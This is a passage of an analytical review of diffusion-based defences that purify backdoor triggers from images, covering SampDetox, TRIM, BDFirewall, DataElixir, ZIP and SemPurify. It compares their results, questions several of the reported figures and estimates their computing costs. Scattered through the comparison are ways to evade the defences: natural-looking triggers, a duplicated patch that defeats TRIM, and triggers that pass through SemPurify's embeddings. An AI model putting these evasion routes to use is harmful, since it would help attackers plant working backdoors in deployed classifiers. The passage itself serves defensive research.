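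The second stage barely lowers the ASR of the faint triggers. WaNet's goes from 5.60% to 5.59%, and those of LF and BPP don't change. If a faint warp survives the first stage, the input and output look alike, so the map shows nothing suspicious.

The GTSRB results are encouraging for the carmaker's case, a checkerboard on a traffic sign. With SampDetox, ASR was 1.95% and PA was 93.49%, while CA fell only from 95.18% to 94.56%.

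Yang and colleagues fixed the first stage at 20 steps, varied the second stage's maximum noise level, and chose 120 steps for it. The figures are averages over the BadNets, SIG, LC, TrojanNN and Dynamic attacks.

| Maximum step $t_2$ | CA | PA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 92.19% | 60.90% | 30.07% |
| 60 | 92.02% | 73.32% | 19.32% |
| 80 | 91.86% | 79.38% | 14.11% |
| 100 | 91.72% | 83.68% | 6.13% |
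| 120 | 92.02% | 85.22% | 2.34% |
| 150 | 91.85% | 84.92% | 2.28% |
| 200 | 92.26% | 81.87% | 2.30% |
| 250 | 92.39% | 77.03% | 2.29% |

CA stays flat up to 250 steps, as expected from selective purification, since clean photos have few suspicious regions. Too much noise lowers only PA, which falls by eight points between 120 and 250 steps as the denoiser redraws more of each suspicious region. This leaves the carmaker with no guide for choosing the number of steps. In the first stage, a CA test on clean photos could at least reveal too much noise, but here it would give the same result at 40 steps, which lets 30% of attacks through, as at 120.

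The sweep's CA is implausibly high, as already noted, and its ASR at 120 steps is too low to fit the main results. SIG's ASR of 11.03% in the main table would alone add 2.2 points to a five-attack average. That leaves almost none of the sweep's figure for the other four attacks, which each have an ASR between 1.45% and 2.11% in the main table. The trend across the rows is probably sound, but the exact values are less certain.

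### Triggers that the denoiser takes for ordinary content

Yang and colleagues tried to defeat SampDetox by training a BadNets classifier on noisy images, so that it would recognise the checkerboard trigger through noise. With noise settings from 0.1 to 0.3, the ASR after SampDetox was 2.16% to 2.33%, about the same as for the ordinary attack.

That attacker made the classifier more tolerant of noise but kept a trigger that the diffusion model does not reproduce well. Choosing a trigger that the model would reproduce is more promising. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method and give physical objects as the typical example. If the trigger is a natural-looking object of a kind the model learned to generate, the denoiser reproduces it, the map stays blank, and the second stage leaves the trigger unchanged.

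The SampDetox paper also tests its method against Refool, DFST and CBA. Refool's trigger is a reflection like those on a window pane, and DFST disguises its trigger as a change of style. On CIFAR-10, SampDetox reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of both to below 2%. Fairly weak noise destroyed both triggers, which had average robustness scores of 0.076 and 0.137, so SampDetox didn't need to locate them. CBA combines two natural images and uses the combination as the trigger. Its ASR fell only from 90.17% to 37.28%, and accuracy on poisoned images (PA) reached just 38.45%.

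### Repainting a region and querying the classifier

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method, TRIM, uses the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network for outlining objects, to find regions in the photo. It drops very small regions and those covering more than a quarter of the photo, since the large ones probably contain the main object or the background. It then repaints the remaining regions one at a time and flags each one that changes the classifier's label. Finally, it merges all flagged regions into one mask and repaints them together in the original photo.

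For large photos, TRIM repaints the flagged pixels with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model that can fill in a masked area to match its surroundings. For CIFAR-10, it uses a classical algorithm that fills in the masked area from neighbouring pixels, so those results don't involve diffusion. In both cases, TRIM replaces the flagged pixels completely, so there is no noise level to choose, and a patch fully inside the mask cannot leave a remnant.

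TRIM also stores its earlier decisions, describing each region by features from a separate pretrained network. If a new region closely resembles an old one, TRIM reuses the earlier decision and skips the repainting and the query. After 1,000 photos, only 10.23% of the regions on CIFAR-10 and 27.66% on ImageNet-10 still needed repainting. ImageNet-10 appears to be the same dataset as Imagenette, since it has the same numbers of training and test images.

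| Test | CA before | CA after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of five attacks | 91.89% | 85.83% | 97.94% | 3.77% |
| ImageNet-10, average of five attacks | 81.58% | 76.81% | 78.45% | 5.06% |
| CIFAR-10, two separate triggers | 89.73% | 84.13% | 91.56% | 3.45% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger in several scattered parts | 86.45% | 84.56% | 88.21% | 2.03% |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 90.56% | 86.03% | 98.12% | 16.34% |
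| ImageNet-10, natural-looking objects (VSSC) | 84.17% | 78.73% | 91.61% | 5.13% |

The VSSC result matters because SampDetox is weakest against natural-looking objects. TRIM only requires that the trigger control the label, not that it look strange. TRIM is weakest against the input-aware attack. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that patterns made for a single photo rarely match a stored trigger and are hard to isolate as a region. SampDetox left an ASR of only 1.45% against this attack, which Yang and colleagues call Dynamic.

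TRIM reduced Blended, one of the five attacks in the averages, to about 6% on both benchmarks. This is surprising for a method that repaints only small regions, since Blended normally covers every pixel. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe the triggers in this comparison as 3×3 pixels, so their Blended trigger may be a translucent patch. If so, the result is not evidence that TRIM can remove a pattern spread over the whole photo.

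On clean photos, TRIM can mistake real content for a trigger. If it repaints the 3 on a clean "speed limit 30" sign, the label may well change, and TRIM would then flag the digit and paint over it. Its example of a patched stop sign doesn't address this risk, because the trigger was still in the photo and controlled the label even when single letters were repainted. On GTSRB, CA fell by 1.3 points for the BadNets classifier, 7.0 for Blended and 9.2 for the physical patch.

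TRIM's settings affect accuracy on clean photos even more. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested several values on part of ImageNet-10, where CA was 79.11% without a defence. When they lowered the similarity needed to reuse an old verdict from 0.95 to 0.80, CA fell from 73.1% to 24.9%, probably because TRIM then applied wrong verdicts to many harmless regions in later photos. These results are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that TRIM is robust across a wide range of settings.

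TRIM has a stated limitation with photos that contain several triggers. It tests regions one at a time, so it can miss a weak trigger while a stronger one still controls the label. It can also miss triggers that work together if removing any single one leaves the label unchanged. An attacker could easily exploit this by putting the same patch in two corners. If either copy alone activates the backdoor, repainting one doesn't change the label, so TRIM flags neither.

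This situation evidently did not arise often in the two-trigger test, where the ASR was 3.45%, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say that this result guarantees nothing for other combinations. In the main text, they describe repainting all flagged regions together, but in an appendix they say that a realistic deployment would remove only the first trigger it detects.

### Training a network to recognise triggers

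*BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) criticises SampDetox for judging visibility by SSIM over the whole image. It argues that SampDetox may add too little noise to the BadNets patch, which gets a low visibility score even though it completely replaces the pixels it covers. This criticism applies to the visibility study, but the second stage of SampDetox scores each pixel's surroundings separately, so the size of the photo doesn't dilute the patch's effect on the score.

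BDFirewall sorts triggers by what they do to the area they cover and removes each kind with a different tool:

- **Patches** replace pixels outright. One network marks the clean parts of the photo, and another fills in the rest.
- **Overlays** such as Blended and SIG mix a pattern into the photo. A third network estimates the pattern, and BDFirewall subtracts it.
- **Faint triggers** such as WaNet break easily. BDFirewall adds 20 steps of noise to the whole photo and denoises it, much like the first stage of SampDetox.

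The order matters because changing the whole photo first would blur the sharp edges that reveal a patch, and adding noise before the subtraction would make an overlay harder to separate.

The defender has to train the first three networks on clean photos with artificial triggers added. BDFirewall is therefore not zero-shot, since it needs clean data for training, whereas Yu and colleagues say the data is used to set thresholds. BDFirewall is query-free, and the carmaker could probably supply the clean data, since photos of ordinary traffic signs are easy to collect.

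The artificial triggers also reflect assumptions about the attack. Li and colleagues train the overlay network on clean photos with patterns mixed in at rates from 0.1 to 0.4, then test it against a Blended trigger with a rate of 0.2. The network has therefore been trained on triggers made in the same way as the test trigger, though not on the cartoon it uses.

The subtraction cannot work as published. If $w$ is the blending rate, the triggered photo is $(1-w)\,x + w\,\Delta$. The training objective asks the network to output the full pattern $\Delta$, and BDFirewall subtracts this output from the photo:

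$$(1-w)\,x + w\,\Delta - \Delta = (1-w)\,(x-\Delta)$$

At a blending rate of 0.2, this would leave a negative of the trigger four times as strong as the original overlay. Presumably the network learns to output only the trigger's contribution, $w\,\Delta$.

Li and colleagues report that BDFirewall reduces ASR by an average of 33.25% and raises PA by 29.64% compared with earlier defences. If these are percentage points, ZIP and SampDetox must have done much worse in these experiments than in those of Yang and colleagues, where they left average ASRs of only 8.76% and 3.63% on CIFAR-10.

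### Cleaning a training set

All these methods leave the backdoor in the classifier. A company that trains its own classifier could instead clean the training images, so that the network never learns to link the trigger to the target label. Yang and colleagues used SampDetox to purify the poisoned training images but kept the attacker's false labels, and the resulting classifiers had an ASR of 1.45% to 2.01%.

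*DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) is designed to remove triggers from poisoned images, and it also finds those images and corrects their labels. It first trains a classifier on the suspect dataset, so the classifier learns the backdoor too. It then noises and denoises each image several times, saves images from the last few steps of every round, and has the classifier label them. If a trigger disappears during this process, the classifier's label should change from the attacker's target label to the true one.

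Suppose that DataElixir saves 20 pictures of a bird with a patch and the false label "airplane". If the classifier labels 12 of them "airplane" and 8 "bird", the second most common label has a count of 8. DataElixir compares this count with a threshold and sorts the images into three groups:

| Group | Count of the second most common label | What the saved pictures show |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | below the threshold | all have the label given in the dataset |
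| Poisoned | below the threshold | all agree on a different label |
| Suspicious | at or above the threshold | the labels are split |

The suspicious group also contains clean images that the noise has damaged. DataElixir separates these from poisoned images by looking for patterns across the whole dataset. Poisoned images share one false label but come from many classes, so their labels vary after purification. If unusually many suspicious images share a label, and their labels after purification are unusually varied, DataElixir treats the shared label as the attacker's target. An attack with a different target for each class might escape this test because no single label would stand out.

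DataElixir repairs only the suspect images that carry the target label. It replaces each one with a saved picture that differs clearly from the original. Images in the poisoned group get the label that their saved pictures share. For the suspicious group, DataElixir trains a fresh classifier on the data it has already cleaned and uses its predictions to help find the true label. On CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues found that DataElixir's final classifiers were 2.81% to 17.27% more accurate on average than those from four other dataset-cleaning methods, and had an ASR 10.73% to 84.81% lower.

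The carmaker has no training set to clean, but Yu and colleagues describe DataElixir as adaptable to inference too. The sorting rule could fail there if a trigger survives every round, because the classifier would then give all the saved pictures the target label. Those labels would be as consistent as a clean photo's, so DataElixir would leave the photo unchanged. Each poisoned image missed this way at inference is a successful attack, whereas a few missed in a training set may not be enough to teach a network the backdoor.

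## How the defence depends on what the diffusion model has seen

When noise or blur has removed part of a photo, a denoiser fills the gap with something like the images it learned from. Purification works if this removes the trigger and leaves the content alone. Shi and colleagues expect both because faces, cars and buildings make up most of a photo and are typical of what a pretrained image generator has learned, while mosaic patches and coloured noise are unlikely to appear in its training images. Their argument contains two separate claims:

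1. The photo's content lies inside the training distribution.
2. The trigger lies outside it.

Both claims rest on the comparison made earlier for the patch, that an ideal denoiser alters a photo only if the altered version was sufficiently more common in the training distribution. The defender wants the denoiser to remove the trigger without changing the photo's content, for example from "speed limit 30" to "speed limit 80". If the training images include very few traffic signs, the denoiser may change what a sign shows. If they include many signs with stickers, a sticker trigger is more likely to survive. Real networks also make errors, probably more on unfamiliar images.

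### Which images each diffusion model learned from

The published experiments used quite different diffusion models, and the papers do not always identify them.

| Defence and experimenters | Benchmark | Diffusion model | Did it learn from the benchmark's own images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP, Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, Imagenette | A pretrained OpenAI model | Not stated, but likely for Imagenette |
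| SampDetox, Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Yes |
| SampDetox, Yang and colleagues | GTSRB, Tiny-ImageNet | A pretrained model "for each dataset" | Probably |
| ZIP and Sancdifi, Yang and colleagues | The same three | The same models as SampDetox | As for SampDetox |
| SampDetox, Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, Imagenette | Not named | Not stated |
| SemPurify, Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, Imagenette | An existing restoration model built on a text-to-image model | No fine-tuning on them |

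If ZIP purified Imagenette photos with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, that model's training data included most of the test photos. Shi and colleagues cite Dhariwal and Nichol's *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) as the source of their model, and OpenAI trained the general-purpose models from that paper on ImageNet. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the version used to test ZIP has 3,936 test photos. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photos per class, or 500 for ten classes, so more than 3,400 of the test photos must come from ImageNet's training set.

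This weakens the zero-shot claim, because a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 has learned from clean samples of the task, even if somebody else trained it. The carmaker could download such a model for a public benchmark, but probably not for photos from its own cameras.

### Content outside the training distribution

Yang and colleagues tested how much the training images matter by running SampDetox on CIFAR-10 with three diffusion models: one trained on CIFAR-10, one trained on ImageNet, and the ImageNet model fine-tuned on 5% of CIFAR-10's test images. They excluded those test images from the evaluation. The figures below are averages over their ten attacks, except that PA is averaged separately for the five attacks they class as visible and the five they class as invisible.

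| Training images | CA | PA, visible triggers | PA, invisible triggers | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.62% | 81.63% | 86.86% | 3.63% |
| ImageNet | 88.16% | 73.69% | 85.56% | 3.55% |
| ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | 88.47% | 81.64% | 86.28% | 3.58% |

Switching to the ImageNet model barely changes CA or ASR, but it lowers PA for visible triggers by eight points. SampDetox adds strong noise only where a trigger seems likely, so the model has to redraw more of the photo there. The ImageNet model still removes the trigger but is worse at restoring the content around it. Fine-tuning on 500 clean images from the task recovers the lost PA, but the defence is then no longer zero-shot.

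CIFAR-10 is an easy test because its animals and vehicles also appear in ImageNet. Faces are harder because recognising a person depends on small differences between similar images. To test faces, Yang and colleagues took 380 photos of each of 100 people from MS-Celeb-1M, a large celebrity dataset. Each table cell gives CA, PA and ASR in per cent.

| Training images | BadNets | WaNet |
|---|---|---|
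| No defence | 94.38 / 1.27 / 99.32 | 94.61 / 1.96 / 97.05 |
| The same subset of MS-Celeb-1M | 92.06 / 91.65 / 1.36 | 91.83 / 91.12 / 1.29 |
| Another subset of MS-Celeb-1M | 90.27 / 89.73 / 1.31 | 89.92 / 90.05 / 1.22 |
| ImageNet | 55.47 / 52.06 / 1.57 | 72.35 / 62.26 / 1.25 |
| ImageNet, then MS-Celeb-1M | 88.56 / 89.27 / 1.47 | 89.43 / 89.32 / 1.30 |

With the ImageNet model, SampDetox still removes the triggers just as well, but the classifier now mistakes many of the people for others. Under the BadNets attack, it misidentifies almost half of the faces, with or without a trigger.

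The table also helps to judge the zero-shot problem. Training the diffusion model on the benchmark's own subset raises accuracy by only one to two points over training it on another subset of the same collection. Training it on faces instead of general photos raises CA by 17 to 35 points. If this holds for other kinds of images, overlap between training and test photos inflates the published results only slightly, but a defender still needs a diffusion model trained on the right kind of image.

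The ImageNet model must be making errors on faces, because SampDetox's first stage adds too little noise to explain the damage by itself. An ideal denoiser could still easily tell two people apart at that noise level. SampDetox's second stage may then make these errors worse. It treats any region that the first stage restores badly as a possible trigger, so if the model restores an ordinary eye or mouth badly, that region gets more noise and the same model has to redraw it.

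Without a defence, both classifiers identify about 94.5% of the clean faces, but after purification with the ImageNet model their accuracy differs by 17 points. Training on some warped photos may have made the WaNet classifier more tolerant of distorted faces.

Medical images would test the first claim even more severely. Shi's and Yang's groups both mention healthcare as a use of machine learning, but neither they nor Yu's group tested medical images. If a hospital purified chest X-rays with a diffusion model that learned mostly from healthy lungs, the model might smooth away a small tumour because it is a rare local pattern, like a trigger. Even a model trained on X-rays could do this, because the findings most important to a patient may be rare in its training images.

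Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ZIP may work less well on highly specific images outside the diffusion model's training distribution. They suggest using a more suitable pretrained model or fine-tuning the existing one on such images. With fine-tuning, the defence would no longer be zero-shot. Fine-tuning is also risky if the new images come from the same unreliable source as the classifier's training data, because the diffusion model would learn to reproduce the trigger if enough of them contained it.

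### SampDetox on traffic signs

Two groups ran SampDetox on GTSRB and got very different results. Yang and colleagues report an average CA of 94.84% across ten attacks, 2.1 points below the undefended classifiers. In the five attacks Yu and colleagues tested, SampDetox lowered average CA from 98.08% to 51.94%.

Yu's group used a ResNet-34 classifier. Yang's group used a different network for its main results but repeated the experiments with ResNet-34, so the table compares classifiers of the same design. Both groups' cartoon attack blends a Hello Kitty picture into the image. Each cell gives CA, PA and ASR after purification, in per cent.

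| Attack | Yang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.44 / 90.44 / 1.48 | 54.83 / 53.95 / 4.06 |
| Blended cartoon | 91.78 / 88.58 / 3.96 | 51.63 / 43.90 / 10.41 |
| WaNet | 92.66 / 88.19 / 5.63 | 48.35 / 43.31 / 7.15 |

These figures show that the same named defence can preserve traffic signs in one group's experiments and ruin them in another's. They also show that purification itself caused most of the damage in the second case, since clean signs were affected almost as much as triggered ones. The classifier's design cannot be the reason.

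An unsuitable diffusion model is a plausible cause, but this is an inference, because Yu and colleagues don't name the model they used for SampDetox. They say they set up every rival defence to run without clean data from the task, which seems to rule out a diffusion model trained on GTSRB. The results also resemble those for faces purified with the ImageNet model, with about half the clean photos mislabelled and a low ASR.

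The CIFAR-10 results count against this explanation. When Yang's group switched from a CIFAR-10 model to an ImageNet model, average CA fell by half a point, compared with 11.2 points in the runs by Yu's group. Using a diffusion model trained on other images could explain that loss by itself only if the model was much less suitable than Yang's ImageNet model.

The cause could instead be a difference in implementation, such as using a linear noise schedule or following the second-stage formula literally when it appears to be misprinted. Enlarging 32×32 signs to fit a bigger model could also change the outcome. Running the same implementation on GTSRB with a model trained on traffic signs and then with a general one would separate the effect of the training images from these other causes.

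The carmaker could at least detect this failure in advance without any triggered photos, because the purifier makes the classifier mislabel half of the clean signs.

In the GTSRB tests by Shi and colleagues, ZIP did well with what was probably a general diffusion model. But blurring alone already preserved most of the classifier's accuracy, so the model had little left to restore. The blurred copy also limits how much a model unfamiliar with traffic signs can damage a sign's overall shape and colour. A general model can therefore be good enough when the blurred copy already contains most of what the classifier needs.

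### Triggers inside the training distribution

The second claim fails if the diffusion model has learned to generate the trigger. Yang and colleagues expect such a trigger to survive SampDetox if it is also visible and among the features the classifier uses to recognise images, as with CBA's combined natural images.

SampDetox can remove a trigger even when the diffusion model's training data includes the object the trigger depicts. TrojanNN's trigger is a picture of a white apple, and ImageNet includes photos of apples. With the ImageNet diffusion model, SampDetox still reduced TrojanNN's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 1.69%, slightly lower than with the CIFAR-10 model. A white apple pasted over a photo of a truck probably looks nothing like a photo of an apple, so the combination may still be unfamiliar to the model.

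An attacker would do better to use a trigger that normally appears where it is placed, such as sunglasses on a face or a sticker on a street sign. If the carmaker fine-tuned a diffusion model on real street photos so that it would preserve the content of signs, the model could also learn that signs sometimes have stickers. It would then be less likely to remove the yellow Post-it that Gu and colleagues used as a trigger. The fine-tuning experiments by Yang's group would not reveal this problem, because they used artificial triggers.

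A wider range of training images therefore makes the first claim more likely to hold and the second less likely. This matters for purifiers built on text-to-image models, which are trained on photos, drawings and cartoons of a very wide range of subjects.

### SemPurify: describing the photo before blurring it

SemPurify, the method of Yu and colleagues, addresses the first claim by giving the diffusion model a description of the photo. ZIP's model has to infer from a blurred copy what the missing detail should look like. SemPurify collects information about the content before it blurs anything. It has three stages:

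1. **Describe.** The Recognize Anything Model (RAM), a pretrained image tagger, converts the original photo $x_p$ into semantic embeddings $S_e$, which are lists of numbers that encode its visual features. A second part of RAM turns these embeddings into tags $S_t$, such as "church", "tower" and "cloudy".
2. **Blur.** SemPurify blurs the original photo to damage any trigger, which gives a copy $x^+$.
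3. **Restore.** A text-to-image diffusion model generates a new photo under the guidance of the copy, the tags and the embeddings.

The text-to-image model works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent and written $z$. One reverse step is

$$z_{t-1} = \mathcal{D}(z_t,\,t,\,x^+,\,S_e,\,S_t) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon_t$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the denoising network with its added guidance and $\epsilon_t$ is fresh noise. After the last step, a decoder turns the latent back into a photo.

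SemPurify feeds each kind of guidance into the network differently. The blurred copy goes through ControlNet, an add-on network that passes the structure of an image to a text-to-image model. The tags go through the model's existing cross-attention layers, which match parts of a picture to words in a prompt. SemPurify adds more cross-attention layers for the embeddings. The original text-to-image model stays frozen during training, so only the ControlNet, the encoder for the blurred copy and the added layers change.

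Yu and colleagues took these parts from an existing checkpoint of SeeSR, a method for enlarging real-world photos, rather than training them on the benchmarks. SemPurify therefore needs no clean images from the task. However, the defender must be able to trust both the purifier and the tagger, since an attacker can plant a backdoor in a diffusion model as well as in a classifier.

### What SemPurify achieves

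The table gives averages over five attacks: BadNets, PhysicalBA, Blended, Semantic Blended and WaNet.

| Benchmark | CA, no defence | CA | ASR | PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.36% | 86.29% | 1.19% | 85.00% |
| GTSRB | 98.08% | 90.81% | 2.35% | 85.76% |
| Imagenette | 86.15% | 83.71% | 3.18% | 82.57% |

SemPurify had the highest average PA on all three benchmarks among the six defences Yu and colleagues ran. It also changed clean photos less than the other diffusion methods. Its average SSIM on clean photos was 0.86, compared with 0.76 for SampDetox, 0.70 for ZIP and 0.60 for DataElixir.

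Traffic signs are still the most difficult images. CA falls by 7.3 points on GTSRB, compared with 3.1 on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on Imagenette. RAM's vocabulary comes from frequently used tags, which may identify a traffic sign without giving the number on it. If so, the tags help the diffusion model draw a sign but not choose between a 3 and an 8. Results for the carmaker's patch attack are better than the average, with a CA of 93.44%, a PA of 92.77% and an ASR of 0.39%.

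The cartoon attack is a partial test of whether a broader training distribution protects familiar triggers. Semantic Blended mixes in a cartoon at half the rate that Blended uses for random noise, yet its ASR after SemPurify is higher on every benchmark:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, rate 0.2 | 1.17% | 0.15% | 0.28% |
| Cartoon, rate 0.1 | 2.37% | 5.27% | 6.11% |

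This fits the idea that a diffusion model trained on cartoons tends to keep them. But blurring averages out random noise much more effectively than it removes a large shape, so more of the cartoon than the noise was left when the diffusion model started. Even so, SemPurify stopped most of the cartoon attacks.

Yu and colleagues also tested two other kinds of model. The first was CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space and can classify photos by comparing them with written labels. They attacked it with BadCLIP, which uses a faint perturbation as its trigger. On Caltech101, a benchmark of everyday objects, SemPurify reduced ASR from 98.30% to 0.20%, with a PA of 91.30%. This was an easy test, because shrinking and padding the photos also reduced ASR to 0.90%, with a PA of 91.00%. OxfordPets, a set of cat and dog breeds, was harder: shrinking and padding left an ASR of 47.90%, while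 SemPurify left 3.20%, with a PA of 93.30%.

The second was EDSR, a super-resolution model that turns a small image into a larger, sharper one. Its backdoor makes it produce the attacker's picture instead. SemPurify reduced the SSIM between EDSR's output and that picture from 0.86 to 0.20. On clean inputs, the SSIM between the output and the correct large image fell from 0.89 to 0.78. SemPurify was better than the other four purifiers on both measures, though the task suited it well because its restoration checkpoint was made for super-resolution. The attacker's picture mostly disappeared, but the test has no equivalent of PA, so it does not measure whether EDSR then produced the correct image from a triggered input.

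### What the tags and embeddings contribute

Yu and colleagues ran SemPurify on Imagenette with embeddings alone, tags alone and both together to separate the effects of the two kinds of description. The table covers four of the five attacks.

| Attack | Description used | CA | ASR | PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Embeddings alone | 83.21% | 1.07% | 83.36% |
| | Tags alone | 68.84% | 0.16% | 69.22% |
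| | Both | 83.18% | 0.99% | 83.18% |
| Blended | Embeddings alone | 84.02% | 0.31% | 81.98% |
| | Tags alone | 70.92% | 0.02% | 70.77% |
| | Both | 84.38% | 0.28% | 82.64% |
| Semantic Blended | Embeddings alone | 73.42% | 6.96% | 72.58% |
| | Tags alone | 56.78% | 0.31% | 60.22% |
| | Both | 79.36% | 6.11% | 77.65% |
| WaNet | Embeddings alone | 82.39% | 1.80% | 82.70% |
| | Tags alone | 65.75% | 0.39% | 65.37% |
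| | Both | 76.94% | 1.55% | 76.91% |

Tags alone almost eliminate the attacks, but clean accuracy falls to about 70% or less. A tag such as "church" fits thousands of buildings, and the model may draw one that the classifier doesn't recognise. Embeddings restore 13 to 17 points of clean accuracy. They also raise ASR for every attack in the table, with the largest rise, from 0.31% to 6.96%, for Semantic Blended.

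Yu and colleagues describe the two kinds of description as complementary, but the evidence that tags improve on embeddings comes mainly from Semantic Blended, where adding tags raises CA by 5.9 points and PA by 5.1. For BadNets and Blended, the changes are well under a point. For WaNet, adding tags appears to lower both CA and PA by more than five points.

The WaNet figures are also inconsistent. On Imagenette, the full method has a PA of 82.34% and an ASR of 1.21% against WaNet in the main results, but 76.91% and 1.55% in the ablation. Tags make almost no difference to PA if the main figure is correct, but lower it if the ablation figure is. The values for the other three attacks in the table match the main results, and the paper does not explain why those for WaNet differ.

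The changes in CA are also puzzling. Adding tags raises CA by almost six points for one classifier and lowers it by more than five for another. The clean photos are the same whichever attack the classifier has learned, so the tags should change the purified photos in the same way each time. The classifiers may respond differently to the same changes, or some settings may have differed between runs.

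### Whether the embeddings carry the trigger past the blur

Unlike ZIP, SemPurify gives the diffusion model information from the original photo as well as the blurred copy, because RAM computes the embeddings before the blur. Anything the embeddings encode about the trigger can therefore reach the diffusion model intact.

Yu and colleagues argue that RAM's description stays largely stable when a photo contains a trigger. Their example is a photo of a church with a patch that makes the backdoored classifier answer "dog". The patch adds two tags, "daylight" and "lead to", neither related to dogs. But RAM does not have the classifier's backdoor, so there was no reason to expect a "dog" tag. It matters more whether the description includes the trigger itself, such as the elephant in Semantic Blended. Stable tags also would not show that the embeddings leave out the trigger, because photos with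 quite different embeddings can have the same tags.

The ablation for Semantic Blended is consistent with a leak. With tags alone, the classifier mislabels about 40% of the triggered photos but gives the target label to only 0.31% of them, so accidental errors seem to produce the target label very rarely. With embeddings alone, it makes fewer errors overall but gives the target label over 20 times as often (6.96% ASR), so part of the trigger is probably still working.

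Two explanations remain. The embeddings may contain the elephant, which the diffusion model then draws, or they may only help the model recover detail from the blurred copy, including detail from the elephant that survived the blur. Mixing the inputs would distinguish these explanations. If embeddings from a triggered photo activated the backdoor when combined with a blurred copy of the clean photo, the embeddings alone would be carrying the trigger. If embeddings from the clean photo gave the same ASR when combined with a blurred copy of the triggered photo, the trigger would be coming from the blurred copy.

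The ablation includes neither combination. It also does not test embeddings computed from the blurred copy, which would remove the extra route but might lose some of the detail that makes the embeddings useful. If the embeddings carry the trigger, a stronger blur would not fully solve the problem, and an attacker with a copy of RAM could look for a trigger that its embeddings preserve well.

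## What purification costs per image

SemPurify tags, blurs and redraws every photo it receives. Like any purifier that treats every input, it spends computing time on clean photos as well as triggered ones. If only one sign in a million had a patch, the carmaker would still have to purify a million photos.

### Counting passes through the network

Most of the cost comes from the reverse steps, so the number of passes through the denoising network gives a first estimate.

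| Method | Passes per photo |
|---|---|
| Full reverse process from pure noise | 1,000 |
| ZIP with DDIM, jumping 50 steps at a time | 20 |
| SampDetox at the recommended settings (20 + 120 steps) | 140 |
| SampDetox with DDIM, jumping 20 steps at a time | 7 |

The second stage of SampDetox accounts for 120 of its 140 passes, although it changes little in a clean photo. Yang and colleagues' published algorithm runs the network at every step from 120 down to 1, even when no pixel needs updating, so a clean photo takes as long as a triggered one. An implementation could instead start at the highest noise level any pixel received, but a single badly restored pixel could still make it run most of the steps.

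### Timings on small images

Yang and colleagues measured the average time per CIFAR-10 photo on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. The last column below is the measured time minus the undefended time, divided by the number of passes. This assumes that every measurement includes classification and that ZIP with DDIM used its published 20 passes.

| Defence | Seconds per photo | Milliseconds per pass |
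|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0435 | – |
| SampDetox with DDIM | 0.0651 | 3.1 |
| ZIP with DDIM | 0.3526 | 15.5 |
| Sancdifi | 0.4516 | – |
| BDMAE | 0.4735 | – |
| SampDetox | 0.4953 | 3.2 |
| ZIP | 13.917 | 13.9 |

DDIM makes SampDetox's purification about 21 times faster, close to what 20 times fewer passes would predict. It makes ZIP about 45 times faster with 50 times fewer passes.

The number of passes explains only part of the difference in running time between the two methods. Without DDIM, ZIP needs about seven times as many passes as SampDetox but takes 31 times as long to purify a photo. Each ZIP pass therefore takes more than four times as long, although Yang and colleagues say that both methods used the same diffusion models. ZIP also pools and enlarges the picture at each step, but those operations take far too little time to account for the difference.

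SampDetox with DDIM takes 50% longer than using no defence, although Yang and colleagues conclude that the two take about the same time. The comparison also depends on a surprisingly slow baseline. Classifying one small photo took 13 times as long as one pass through the diffusion network, so the baseline probably includes some fixed overhead, such as loading data. With a faster classifier, purification would make up most of the total time.

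It is also unclear whether the fast version is as accurate, because the sampler is not specified for the main accuracy results. With jumps of 20 steps, the first stage takes a single pass. That should work reasonably well because the noise is weak at step 20, but the second stage has to restore much noisier regions in about six passes.

Sancdifi makes 2,000 queries per photo. Run one at a time at 0.0435 seconds each, they would take 87 seconds, which is longer than Sancdifi's time, so Yang and colleagues must have processed many at once on their own machine. The carmaker would have to send all 2,000 queries to the vendor.

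### Timings on larger images

Yu and colleagues measured the running time and peak memory use of six defences on 50 Imagenette photos of 256×256 pixels, using an A100 data-centre graphics card.

| Defence | Seconds per photo | Peak GPU memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 0.0047 | 100.7 |
| BDMAE | 0.2085 | 451.5 |
| SemPurify | 0.5101 | 5,764.6 |
| ZIP | 1.0441 | 1,579.3 |
| SampDetox | 12.2146 | 1,737.1 |
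| DataElixir | 15.2913 | 1,632.1 |

In Yu and colleagues' measurements, SampDetox is almost 12 times slower than ZIP, whereas Yang and colleagues found ZIP 28 times slower than SampDetox when neither method used DDIM. The most likely explanation is that Yu and colleagues ran ZIP with DDIM, as the ZIP paper does, and SampDetox without it, which would mean 20 passes for ZIP and 140 for SampDetox. ZIP is also faster in Yang and colleagues' measurements when only ZIP uses DDIM, taking 0.3526 seconds compared with 0.4953 for SampDetox.

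If this explanation is right, SampDetox takes about 87 milliseconds per pass on the larger photos and ZIP takes about 52, so the seven-fold difference in the number of passes accounts for most of the gap in running time.

Image size explains much of the rise in SampDetox's total time. A 256×256 photo has 64 times as many pixels as a 32×32 one, and each pass took about 27 times as long. Time doesn't have to grow in proportion to pixel count, because a small photo may leave much of a graphics card idle. The two groups also used different cards and probably different networks, so the effect of size alone is unclear from these figures.

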